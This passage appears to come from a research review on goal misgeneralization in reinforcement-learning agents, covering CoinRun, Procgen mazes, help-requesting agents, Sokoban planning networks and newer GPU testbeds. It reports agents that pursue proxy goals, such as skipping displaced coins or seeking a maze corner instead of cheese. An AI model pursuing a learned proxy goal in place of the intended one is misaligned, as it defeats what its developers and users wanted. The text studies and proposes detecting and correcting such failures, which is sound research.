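At size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, the feedback made no difference. During the resumed training, the agent never reached the corner without also reaching the cheese, so the reward model had nothing to penalize. GPT-4 had judged episodes from levels that distinguish the two goals, but the agent could benefit only if its own training mazes also separated them to some extent. The method therefore seems to strengthen a weak signal but not to supply a missing one. Nait El Barj and Sautory also say that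 the agent always learned a location rather than a feature, whichever reward it trained on. They may mean only the small regions, but if this applies to regions of every size, the higher scores do not show that the agent learned to seek cheese.

GPT-4 was better at judging the task than at doing it. Given 100 example paths, half of which reached the cheese, it correctly said whether the path did so in 77% of cases. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, although none needed more than three moves. The researchers see this as promising for supervising agents at tasks the supervisor cannot do. Current models are far better than GPT-4 Turbo and would probably make fewer mistakes as judges, but better judgement would not help at size 1.

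### Two candidate goals and one question

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI tried to make the rival goals explicit. They trained a *CoinRun* agent on ordinary levels, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward information. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), compared these unlabelled levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

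ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how ACE finds the candidates. But the paper classes it as a "diversification" method. These methods train several models on the same labelled data and push them to rely on different features. One such method makes the models' predictions on unlabelled examples as independent of each other as possible. Unlabelled levels with a coin halfway along give such a method examples where a model that detects "at the end wall" would disagree with one that detects "at the coin".

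The researchers tried two ways of using the candidate rewards. A "prudent" agent maximized their average. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and chose the one that deserved a reward. This choice, a single bit of information, selected the coin reward. The agent then trained with that reward for 100,000 time steps on levels with displaced coins. The table gives results on 50,000 new levels.

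| Agent | Levels where it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42 |
| ACE, with one human answer | 71.70 |

The paper calls the last result a more than fourfold improvement because it compares how far each agent beat the script (16.20 points against 3.63). The improvement is smaller when measured by missed coins, which fell by just under a third, from about 41% for the standard agent to about 28% for the best ACE agent. Without a score for an agent trained on displaced coins with the true reward, it is hard to know how many of the remaining misses came from a wrong goal and how many from dying on the way.

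The recorded behaviour is better evidence that the goal changed. In one level, with the coin visible behind the agent, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

Averaging makes sense when an agent can pursue both goals in one episode. It would not help in a game like Cheese on a Dish, where reaching either object ends the episode, because the average gives both objects the same value. A person could settle that case by choosing the intended goal, if it is one of the candidates. If both candidates were proxies, the person could only pick the less harmful one.

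### Asking for help too late

An agent could also keep its wrong goal and hand over control in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They ran an ordinary CoinRun agent on levels with displaced coins, and whenever it asked for help, a second agent chose the action for that time step. The second agent had trained on levels with displaced coins and stood in for a human supervisor.

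The agent needs some signal that tells it when to ask. One candidate is the entropy of its action probabilities,

H = −Σ p·log p

which is high when the probabilities are spread out. With Procgen's 15 actions, H is 2.71 if all are equally likely, and about 0.33 if one has a probability of 95% and the rest share the remainder. But entropy measures uncertainty about the next move, not about the goal. To an agent that has learned to run right, the next move is as obvious beside a displaced coin as anywhere else.

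Trinh's team tested entropy and four similar measures for deciding when the agent should ask for help. The four were based on the probability or raw score of either the most likely action or the chosen one. With each of the five measures, the agent earned more reward than it did without help, even when it seldom asked, and none was significantly better than the others. However, the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin.

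The rate of requests for help is also consistent with the concern about confident agents. The researchers set their thresholds on ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, would trigger a request on 20% of time steps there. Each threshold triggered requests at almost the same rate on levels where the coin had been moved. Averaged over whole episodes, the agent was about as confident in its actions on these levels as on ordinary ones.

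Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asks for help at the wall because it realizes that the reward it expected has not come. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent was never trained on what to do at the wall when no coin is there. Late requests can still help in CoinRun because the character can often go back, but they would be useless after an irreversible mistake.

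The team then tried to detect unfamiliar images instead of hesitant actions. They used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats inputs that land far from it as new. This method barely beat the action-based measures when applied to the game images, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did better on the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests for help and when a misplaced coin appeared.

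Asking for help at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action-based measures. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. An agent that asks at random on 10% of time steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any stretch of 20. These experiments therefore mostly show that the expert was useful, and give little evidence that the agent could tell when it needed help.

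Requests for help could be timed better. The researchers trained two more policies directly on levels with displaced coins to decide whether the agent or the expert should act at each step. One policy received the game image, and the other received only the output of the agent's second-to-last layer. Both far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. Because they use the test levels for training, they are upper bounds, not a practical fix. The table shows how often they asked for help.

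| Input to the policy | Coin present (%) | Coin absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4 | 0 |
| Agent's activations | 6.1 | 13.4 |

The policy that used activations tended to ask for help near ledges, where displaced coins often lay, and apparently ignored the coin itself. This result supports the claim that the second-to-last layer contains little usable information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. However, they did not train a probe to look for the coin, which could still be detectable in earlier layers, as the cheese was in the maze network.

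### Help without an expert to practise with

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of requesting help in 19 environments, including 11 Procgen games. The benchmark is called YRC-Bench, for "Yield and Request Control". An agent, the novice, masters its training levels alone and has access to an expert only during the test. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this condition YRC-0.

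The benchmark deducts α·R̄ from the agent's reward for each request for help, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per time step and α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 8 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each request deducts 0.04 points. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about zero. The benchmark combines an agent's results over a range of α values.

Without an expert, developers cannot directly test how readily the novice should ask for help. The researchers instead simulate the situation on the training levels, with a half-trained agent as the novice and the fully trained novice as the expert. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments, but no single method was best in more than three. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the simulation, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

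Policies trained on the test levels did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, these policies did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This extends the CoinRun finding that an agent's own activations are a poor basis for deciding when it needs help.

However, the Procgen part of the benchmark tests a different kind of failure. The novice trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones, and the coin in CoinRun is still at the end, so the novice needs help because it lacks skill. Its hesitation may be more informative here. In Climber, thresholds based on the novice's action scores did statistically as well as the policies trained on the test levels.

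The rehearsal would probably be misleading for an agent with a wrong goal. A half-trained agent is clumsy, so the rehearsal rewards asking for help with difficult jumps. The finished agent that plays the expert would itself run past a displaced coin, but the training levels contain no displaced coins, so the rehearsal wouldn't reveal this. The rehearsal also uses the novice's average score on the test levels to set how weak the half-trained agent should be, and a developer who knows that score already has a warning that something is wrong.

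### Who knows that the levels were ambiguous?

When Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position, they knew beforehand which feature to vary. In the maze experiment, the language model helped identify that feature. It was prompted for ways the agent could fail, and one published answer lists eight, including changing walls, larger mazes, decoy cheese and, second on the list, the location of the cheese. The researchers were building on a known failure, so they followed up only the suggestion about the cheese's location. A developer without this knowledge would have had to test all eight, which is still much easier than starting with no list.

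ACE needs neither a list nor a reward on the new levels, but it can separate the candidate goals only after it has seen levels where they differ. The researchers provided 50 such levels. In practice, an agent might come across them after deployment, so nobody would have to anticipate them. But the agent would have to collect them and get an answer before it did any harm by pursuing the wrong goal.

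In the CoinRun help experiments, neither the agent nor the detectors identified the ambiguity in the goal. The expert had the right goal, so its help would be enough if the agent requested it at the right time, but the agent had no signal that its own goal might be wrong. ACE avoids this problem by keeping both candidate goals until someone chooses between them.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to make the robot itself identify what the demonstrations leave unclear. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was just not paying attention to it.

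The method calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations where the feature mattered and simulations where it did not. For example, if the observed variation in distance to a laptop is nine times as likely when the demonstrator ignores distance, and both possibilities were equally likely at first, there is a 90% chance that the demonstrator ignored it. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's preferences better from these targeted requests than from random ones.

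The method assumes that the robot has a list of possible features, which a language model can help narrow down. Even with a good list, it would probably miss the ambiguity in CoinRun. Every successful run on an ordinary level ends at both the coin and the right-hand end, so the final distance to each doesn't vary. Both would seem to matter to the demonstrator, and the robot would have no reason to ask which one did.

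## Released weights, shared code and the cost of an experiment

Students, newcomers and small grant-funded teams ran many of the CoinRun and Procgen experiments on wrongly learned goals. They could do this because the games take little computing power to run, and because OpenAI and later groups published their code and trained networks.

### What a training run costs

Training an agent takes millions of time steps, so a slow game uses a lot of computing time. Cobbe and colleagues wrote the Procgen games to run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, including the time to draw the images. A standard hard-mode run of 200 million steps takes them about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or about 2,300 steps per second, and uses about 60 CPU core-hours. An easy-mode run of 25 million steps takes about 3 GPU-hours. The researchers call the 200 million figure arbitrary.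 They chose it to follow Atari practice and because the amount of computation was manageable.

The group that moved the coin reported slightly higher compute use in the first version of its paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). Each run took about 30 hours on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. The group trained CoinRun agents with the coin displaced in 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11% of levels. One run at each percentage would take about 150 GPU-hours.

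The group's largest published set of networks consists of 15 maze agents, one for each size of the region where the cheese could appear. Each was trained for 200 million steps, for a total of 3 billion.

| Training | GPU-hours at OpenAI's rate | GPU-hours at Koch and colleagues' rate |
|---|---|---|
| One hard-mode run | 24 | 30 |
| Five CoinRun agents | 120 | 150 |
| Fifteen maze agents | 360 | 450 |

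The 15 maze agents would also need about 900 core-hours. A single GPU could train them all in 15 to 19 days. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the sweep would cost $720 to $900, which a student or a small grant can cover.

These figures exclude failed runs and the search for good training settings, which can cost more than the final experiment. Cobbe and colleagues published settings that work, which reduced this cost for others.

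Researchers still limit how often they repeat a training run. The maze sweep has one network per region size, so a difference between two networks could come from the region or from the random seed. Training three networks per size would have taken 1,350 GPU-hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided the problem by shrinking the maze, which cut the training time for each agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 agents take about 670 GPU-hours instead of 40,000, and the researchers needed that many agents to see how much the preferred goal varies between seeds.

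### What each release allowed

| Release | Source | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen games in an installable package | OpenAI | Training agents, and altering levels by editing the source code |
| Trained networks for CoinRun and all sixteen games | Hilton and colleagues | Studying a capable agent without training one |
| Altered games and training code | Langosco's group | Repeating or extending the tests for wrong goals |
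| Fifteen maze networks | Langosco's group | Looking inside agents known to pursue the wrong goal |
| The procgen-tools library | The maze-network team | Editing mazes and activations and seeing the effect at once |

Hilton and colleagues released their main CoinRun network, the two networks they had blinded to hazards, the agents trained on different numbers of levels, and the code for computing attributions. Their main agent trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times the standard amount. That would take about 240 GPU-hours at OpenAI's usual rate, though their network was smaller and may have run at a different speed.

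jbkjr and Langosco downloaded this network and ran it on levels with displaced coins, where it went past the coin just as their own agents did. The failure was therefore not a quirk of their training code. Their analysis of its features suffered from the mismatch between the original CoinRun and the Procgen version. Hilton pointed out in reply that the release also included a network trained on the Procgen version, so anyone could repeat the analysis without that problem.

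Langosco's group adapted its training code from a version of the Procgen training program that a developer named Lee had published in 2020 for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Max Chiswick, who later worked on the simulated CoinRun episodes, helped adapt it.

The procgen-tools library made the maze agent's behaviour much easier to see. An agent picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, so a few recorded episodes give a noisy picture. The library instead calculates the probabilities at every open square of a maze and draws an arrow there, with components

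x = π(right) − π(left)  and  y = π(up) − π(down)

where π is the probability of each move. According to the forum version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, these maps quickly corrected mistaken ideas about what the mouse tended to do. They do lose some information. A mouse equally likely to go left or right gets no arrow, and neither does one that stays put.

Because Procgen games share an interface, the network has 15 outputs, but the mouse has only five distinct actions. Three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down, and seven do nothing. The library adds up the probabilities of equivalent outputs before drawing the arrows.

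Ulisse Mini built a graphical maze editor, and Alex Turner built a display of the network's activations that updated whenever someone edited the maze. Peli Grietzer used the display to look through the channels that the cheese vector affected and found channel 55. The team later redirected the mouse by changing one number in that channel.

### Keeping old code running

Published code stops working unless someone maintains it. According to OpenAI's package page for *Procgen Benchmark*, the games are in maintenance and will get only bug fixes and minor updates. Cobbe and colleagues have archived the training code for their experiments and expect no updates. The instructions for that code are for Python 3.7 and operating systems from 2016 and 2018.

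Other developers have kept the games usable. MOSAIC's *Procgen*, a documentation page for a software platform that includes the games, directs users of Python 3.11 and later to a substitute package. *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments (Gymnasium port)* replaces two outdated libraries that the original package needed. It changes the Python interface but not the C++ game code, so the rules and level generators should be the same as in earlier experiments. However, the port is of OpenAI's standard games, so anyone who wanted the displaced coins or the corner cheese on a current version of Python would probably have to transfer those changes separately.

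### From OpenAI's maze to a master's thesis

One line of research built on OpenAI's release of Maze, a game where the cheese can be anywhere. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together to work on safety projects, altered the game so that the cheese stayed in or near the top right corner. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had each thought of demonstrating a wrongly learned goal. Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun test, and Langosco and Jacob Pfau modified the games. The 2021 paper gives personal e-mail addresses for all five authors and no institution.

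Turner's team began studying one of the resulting maze networks in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Turner mentored Mini and Grietzer there. They chose an existing network that they expected to be interesting rather than training their own. Their first edit was to subtract the cheese vector. Trim and Grayston, at the University of Victoria, later studied a network from the same source.

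The University of Cape Town thesis examined the same question in Heist, an OpenAI game where an agent has several targets. Its author trained a new agent using the small network design from Hilton and colleagues because it had fewer layers to analyse. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that the author saved 60 versions of the network during training and published the code, so others can check whether the findings hold at other stages of training.

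The researchers who used the maze network saved a modest amount of computing, since training a replacement would take about 30 GPU-hours. They probably saved more in labour, because someone had already altered the game, found settings that worked and confirmed that the agent did something worth explaining.

Most of the money came from organisations that fund AI safety research. AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, supported the work of Langosco's group. Sharkey also had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, and from the German Research Foundation, a public funder. SERI MATS supported Mini and Grietzer, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Austin Meek and part of Turner's work. In *Paper*, the 2023 forum post announcing the published maze study, the team also thanks Lightspeed Grants.

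Large labs still mattered to this research. Hilton's network came from OpenAI, which had also paid for the design of the games. The small teams also got advice from established researchers, including Evan Hubinger, who had proposed the maze experiment, and Rohin Shah, who later published his own study of wrongly learned goals.

### A high-school project on a key vector

Computing the cheese vector requires only two runs of a network and a subtraction, so a beginner can try the method on another agent. Eddie Wei did this at MIT PRIMES, a research programme for high-school students, with Andrew Gritsevskiy as mentor. Wei's paper, *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains the method with four made-up activations. If they are 3, 4, 1 and 2 with a key in view and 1, 1, 0 and 2 without it, the key vector is 2, 3, 1 and 0. Subtracting this vector at later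 steps should make the agent avoid the key.

Wei trained PPO agents in MiniGrid, a free collection of simple grid worlds, instead of using Procgen or the published maze networks. He used a 5-by-5 level with a key and a locked door, and a level with four rooms. These agents see only part of the grid and have separate actions for handling the key and the door. The test is harder than the original because the key may be out of view when Wei subtracts the vector.

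Wei reports in the slides that multiplying the vector by more than about 10 spoils the agent's behaviour and that small multiples have little effect. Wei gives no success rates and lists replicating the maze results in the new environment as future work. The project is good evidence that a school student could set up such an experiment with free software, but it does not yet show that the method works on a second kind of agent.

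### How much depends on the same few networks

Shared networks make results easy to check, because two groups can run different tests on the same agent. But if every group studies that agent, an accident of its training can look like a general fact about reinforcement learning. Some of the main findings have been tested much more than others on agents that someone else trained.

| Finding | Original evidence | Agents trained by others |
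|---|---|---|
| Agents run past displaced coins | Several runs by Langosco's group | OpenAI's network and ten runs by Shah and colleagues agree |
| Agents go to the corner instead of the cheese | Maze agents from Langosco's group | Agents in a rebuilt game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues agree |
| Agents prefer a colour to a shape | One agent for each pair of objects | Many agree, but some equally skilled agents have no preference |
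| A removable buzzsaw feature | One OpenAI network | Partial support from an agent with memory |
| A cheese vector that hides the cheese | One maze network, then 13 of 14 others | None found |
| Eleven channels that follow the cheese | One maze network | None found |

The displaced-coin result has the best support. Shah and colleagues modified CoinRun themselves and used a different training algorithm and network, so a mistake in one group's code cannot explain it. The videos on their website are hand-picked, but their measurements cover all ten runs.

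The apparent preference for colour shows why replication matters. In the 2021 paper, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. In the version published a year later, the agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Together, the results looked like a consistent preference for colour. But both tests offered a red object as the alternative, and an agent that relies on the image's green channel cannot detect red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this explanation, and its limits, by training many agents.

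Chiswick and colleagues found a buzzsaw direction in the memory of a separately trained CoinRun agent, which is the closest thing to a replication of the buzzsaw feature. No similar check exists for the coin features, which jbkjr and Langosco studied in the same network that Hilton and colleagues had used.

Although the evidence on the cheese vector comes from one group, the vector worked on 13 of 14 further networks from separate training runs, so its success is unlikely to be a fluke. But all 15 networks share the same design, training program and kind of maze, and a different network design might represent the cheese differently. Similar vectors worked poorly on the Heist agent, which is weak evidence for this, though that agent also played a different game with several targets. The thesis author calls replication in other environments and designs the most important next step.

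The choice of network could also have affected the conclusions about competing goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* focuses on the agent trained with a 5-by-5 cheese region, which sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 squares. Researchers looking for an agent with more than one goal had a reason to pick the 5-by-5 agent, so it may not be typical.

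The cheese channels are the finding that most needs a second test. Training five new agents with the same 5-by-5 region and different seeds would take only about 150 GPU-hours, or just over six days on one GPU. Inspecting 128 channels per agent by eye would mean checking 640, but a program could find most candidates by moving the cheese and recording which activations moved with it.

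## Newer environments for studying agents' goals and plans

Most Procgen games are poorly suited to studying planning because they require little or no memory and because an agent can usually choose a good move from the current image without working out a long sequence of moves in advance.

Procgen levels are also hard to edit precisely, because moving a single object means changing the source code or building an editing tool. The games are slow by current standards too, because they run on the CPU while the network usually runs on a GPU, and data have to pass between the two throughout training.

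### Sokoban and a network that thinks before it moves

Sokoban is a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The usual training set has 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

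In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games called DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM). The most studied version has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates these numbers using the current image, its own memory, the layer before it, and the neighbouring squares. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first. It has 1.29 million weights, just over a third as many as the maze network with the cheese channels.

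DRC is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting how the board will change, but it still behaves as if it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level raises its success rate by 4.7%.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC agent. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, so it needed just 160 weights to choose among the five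 answers.

The probes did far better than similar probes that received the board itself. Letting the network's probes also use neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the agent dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

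To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's memory, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the turn they wanted. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random ones of similar size.

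| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way (%) | Same, random edit (%) | Agent pushes a box the long way (%) | Same, random edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan decoded by the probes. But the levels were simple and handmade, and the 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, each rotated and reflected to make eight versions.

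### Accurate probes that do not control the agent

Taufeeque's group ran a tougher test on standard hard levels, with a network trained for 2 billion steps. Their edit changes the activations h just enough to raise a probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

where p is the probe's list of weights. If p = (3, 4), the current score h·p is 5 and α is 30, then ‖p‖² is 25, and the edit adds (30 − 5)/25 = 1 times p. The new score is 5 + 25 = 30. If the score is already above α, nothing changes.

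The table gives each probe's F1 score, which is high when the probe predicts most of the moves that happen and few that don't. The next column shows how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. For the last column, the researchers tried every alternative and counted a success if any worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score (%) | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
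|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The "next box" probe was fairly accurate, but editing the network with it had little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that this can happen when a probe detects something that merely correlates with its target property, or when later layers don't use the information. The same caution applies to the probes in the Heist thesis, which were not supported by any such edits.

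Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of those early circles. The researchers trained other agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As that penalty shrank, the agents stood still more, but the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. The circling therefore seems to give the agent time to plan, though an observer who saw only its moves could easily have mistaken it for a lack of skill.

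### How the network extends a route

A year later, members of the same group examined the weights directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that individual channels hold the plan, so it can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent plans to push a box right from there. The researchers classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Some hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, which lets the network plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

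They tested this classification by erasing what channels remembered from the previous step. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The path channels are more numerous, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a 41.3% drop.

The network uses its convolutional filters to build a route. One filter copies activity in the "box right" channel one square to the right, so a route that starts at a box gets longer with each pass. Another extends the route backwards from the target. Other filters produce turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These filters are weaker, so the network tends to continue a route straight where it can.

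Walls produce negative activations. The same filters spread these back along a route that has hit a wall, weakening it until another route can replace it. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the blocked part of the plan remained in 85.1% of tested cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. If two routes lead to the same box, channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains active. Removing the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

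This understanding let the researchers repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded before they reached their targets. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 allowed the network to solve one difficult design at 40 by 40 squares, where it had previously failed at 30 by 30. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows the network getting stuck on the large board at that setting.)

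The researchers found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different seeds. Their account is still incomplete because they could not label 21 channels and cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Other network designs may plan differently, since DRC's memory lines up with the board square by square.

### Does the Sokoban agent have a goal of its own?

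Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer, whereas Langosco's group said its CoinRun agents did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Later evidence that routes compete within the network is a good reason to revise that conclusion, though this competition is not based on the reward each route would earn.

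In one experiment, the researchers loaded the network's memory with two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route, even though the step penalty makes a short route worth more than a long one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter.

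The network therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first, and stronger activations decide near-ties. This usually gives the right answer because all routes grow at about the same speed, so shorter ones tend to finish sooner. Loading the memory separated connecting first from being shorter, much as moving the coin in CoinRun separated the coin from its usual location. The result comes from one level and an artificial starting state, so it is better evidence of how the network chooses than of any failure likely in normal play.

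None of these Sokoban experiments trained an agent with a rival goal. A direct test would always put the targets in the same corner during training and then move them. If the backward routes still started in that corner, the network would be planning competently for the wrong goal, and researchers could see this in the path channels before the agent moved.

### Environments that run on the GPU

JAX is a programming library that compiles Python code for GPUs and similar chips. Thousands of copies of a game written in JAX can run at once on the same chip as the agent's network.

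Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) measured training speeds for their survival game, Craftax, and for Procgen on one machine with an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. Craftax ran at 266,961 steps per second and Procgen at 7,638. At those rates, the standard 200 million steps would take about 12 minutes in Craftax and over 7 hours in Procgen. But the Craftax agents received lists of symbols instead of the images that Procgen agents receive. The researchers say Craftax runs around ten times faster with symbols than with images, so its advantage over Procgen with images could be as small as three or four times.

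The new environments also offer more control over levels. Most reinforcement-learning software has a "reset" command that draws the next level from a built-in distribution. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) replaces it with a command that takes a specific level as input. In its maze, a level consists of the walls, the goal's position and the agent's starting position, so a researcher can create two levels that differ only in where the goal is.

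JaxUED is a library for methods such as robust replay and ACCEL, which choose training levels by regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023), who introduced a similar library called *minimax*, report that such experiments often took several weeks on older software. JaxUED took 1.0 to 1.7 hours to run about 246 million steps, depending on the method, while an older CPU-based program took 63 to 213 hours on different hardware.

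Coward and colleagues found that random levels worked about as well as regret-based selection, using ten runs per method. Agents trained on random levels solved 69% of the test mazes, compared with 66% for robust replay and 72% for ACCEL. These tests measured only whether agents could reach the goal, so evidence that regret-based selection guards against wrong goals has to come from experiments with levels that distinguish the intended goal from wrong ones.

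### Goals that researchers can rewrite

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) makes the goal part of the level. In one task, the agent must put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which replaces both with a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green circle. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle instead makes the task unsolvable. The library stores the rules and goal as short lists of numbers that can change at every reset, and it comes with millions of ready-made combinations.

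The agent sees only part of the grid and, in the standard setup, is not told the rules or the goal. It has to work them out over repeated attempts and remember what it learned. Training runs at nearly a million steps per second on one A100 (a data-centre GPU) and at almost six million on several.

This gives researchers studying wrongly learned goals an exact record of what the reward was for. A failure may be harder to interpret than in CoinRun, though, because the agent might have learned a proxy goal in training or might just have guessed the current goal incorrectly. The standard agents also scored well below the maximum on the hardest set of tasks, even after a trillion training steps, and did much worse on types of goal they had not trained on.

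Craftax is even harder. The agent has to gather materials, make tools and fight through nine floors. The effects of potions change from one episode to the next, so the agent also has to test them and remember the results. According to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best agent at that time averaged only 18% of the maximum reward. When agents are this weak, it is hard to tell whether they fail because they learned the wrong goal or because they lack a skill.

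The reward adds to the difficulty because it covers 65 achievements, each worth between 1 and 8 points. In the original experiments, the strongest agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and these agents were going underground for larger rewards. An observer who expected them to fight zombies might have concluded that they had learned the wrong goal, when they were pursuing the reward more effectively.

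### Choosing a testbed

Recent studies of wrongly learned goals have mostly avoided both Procgen's mazes and these richer games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (the corner-cheese study) and Brown and Young's two-object study each used small, purpose-built mazes, which gave the researchers full control over the levels.

The table gives training speeds in steps per second. Only the Procgen and Craftax figures come from the same machine, and the JaxUED range is calculated from the running times above.

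| Testbed | Visual input | Memory | Planning | Editing levels | Speed | Ground truth about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Small colour images | Little or none | Little, apart from finding routes | Source code or extra tools | 7,638 | Simple reward in CoinRun and Maze, known proxy goals |
| Sokoban | One pixel or set of symbols per square | Board fully visible, but DRC stores its plan | Long, with irreversible moves | Easy to lay out by hand | No comparable figure | Simple reward, no rival goal tested |
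| JaxUED maze | Symbols, partial view | Useful | Finding routes | Exact level given as input | About 40,000 to 68,000 | One goal square |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Symbols, images optional | Needed | Chains of object combinations | Layout, rules and goal | About 1 million | Recorded exactly, usually hidden from the agent |
| Craftax | Symbols or images | Needed | Thousands of steps | Whole game state accessible | 266,961 with symbols | Many rewards that compete |
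| Purpose-built mazes | Images or object maps | None | Finding routes | Full control | No comparable figure | Simple reward, rival goals built in |

Procgen remains a sensible choice for studying how an agent picks out a goal from an image, especially because many trained networks are available. Sokoban is much better for studying planning. Its agents are skilled, their plans are readable, and adding a rival goal would require little more than new levels.

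Some interpretability research has moved to language-model agents, whose environments are far less controlled. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines agents that use websites and hallucinate page elements. According to the paper, earlier studies of how such agents work internally used only toy environments or fixed inputs, and the mechanisms behind their failures in realistic settings are still largely unknown.
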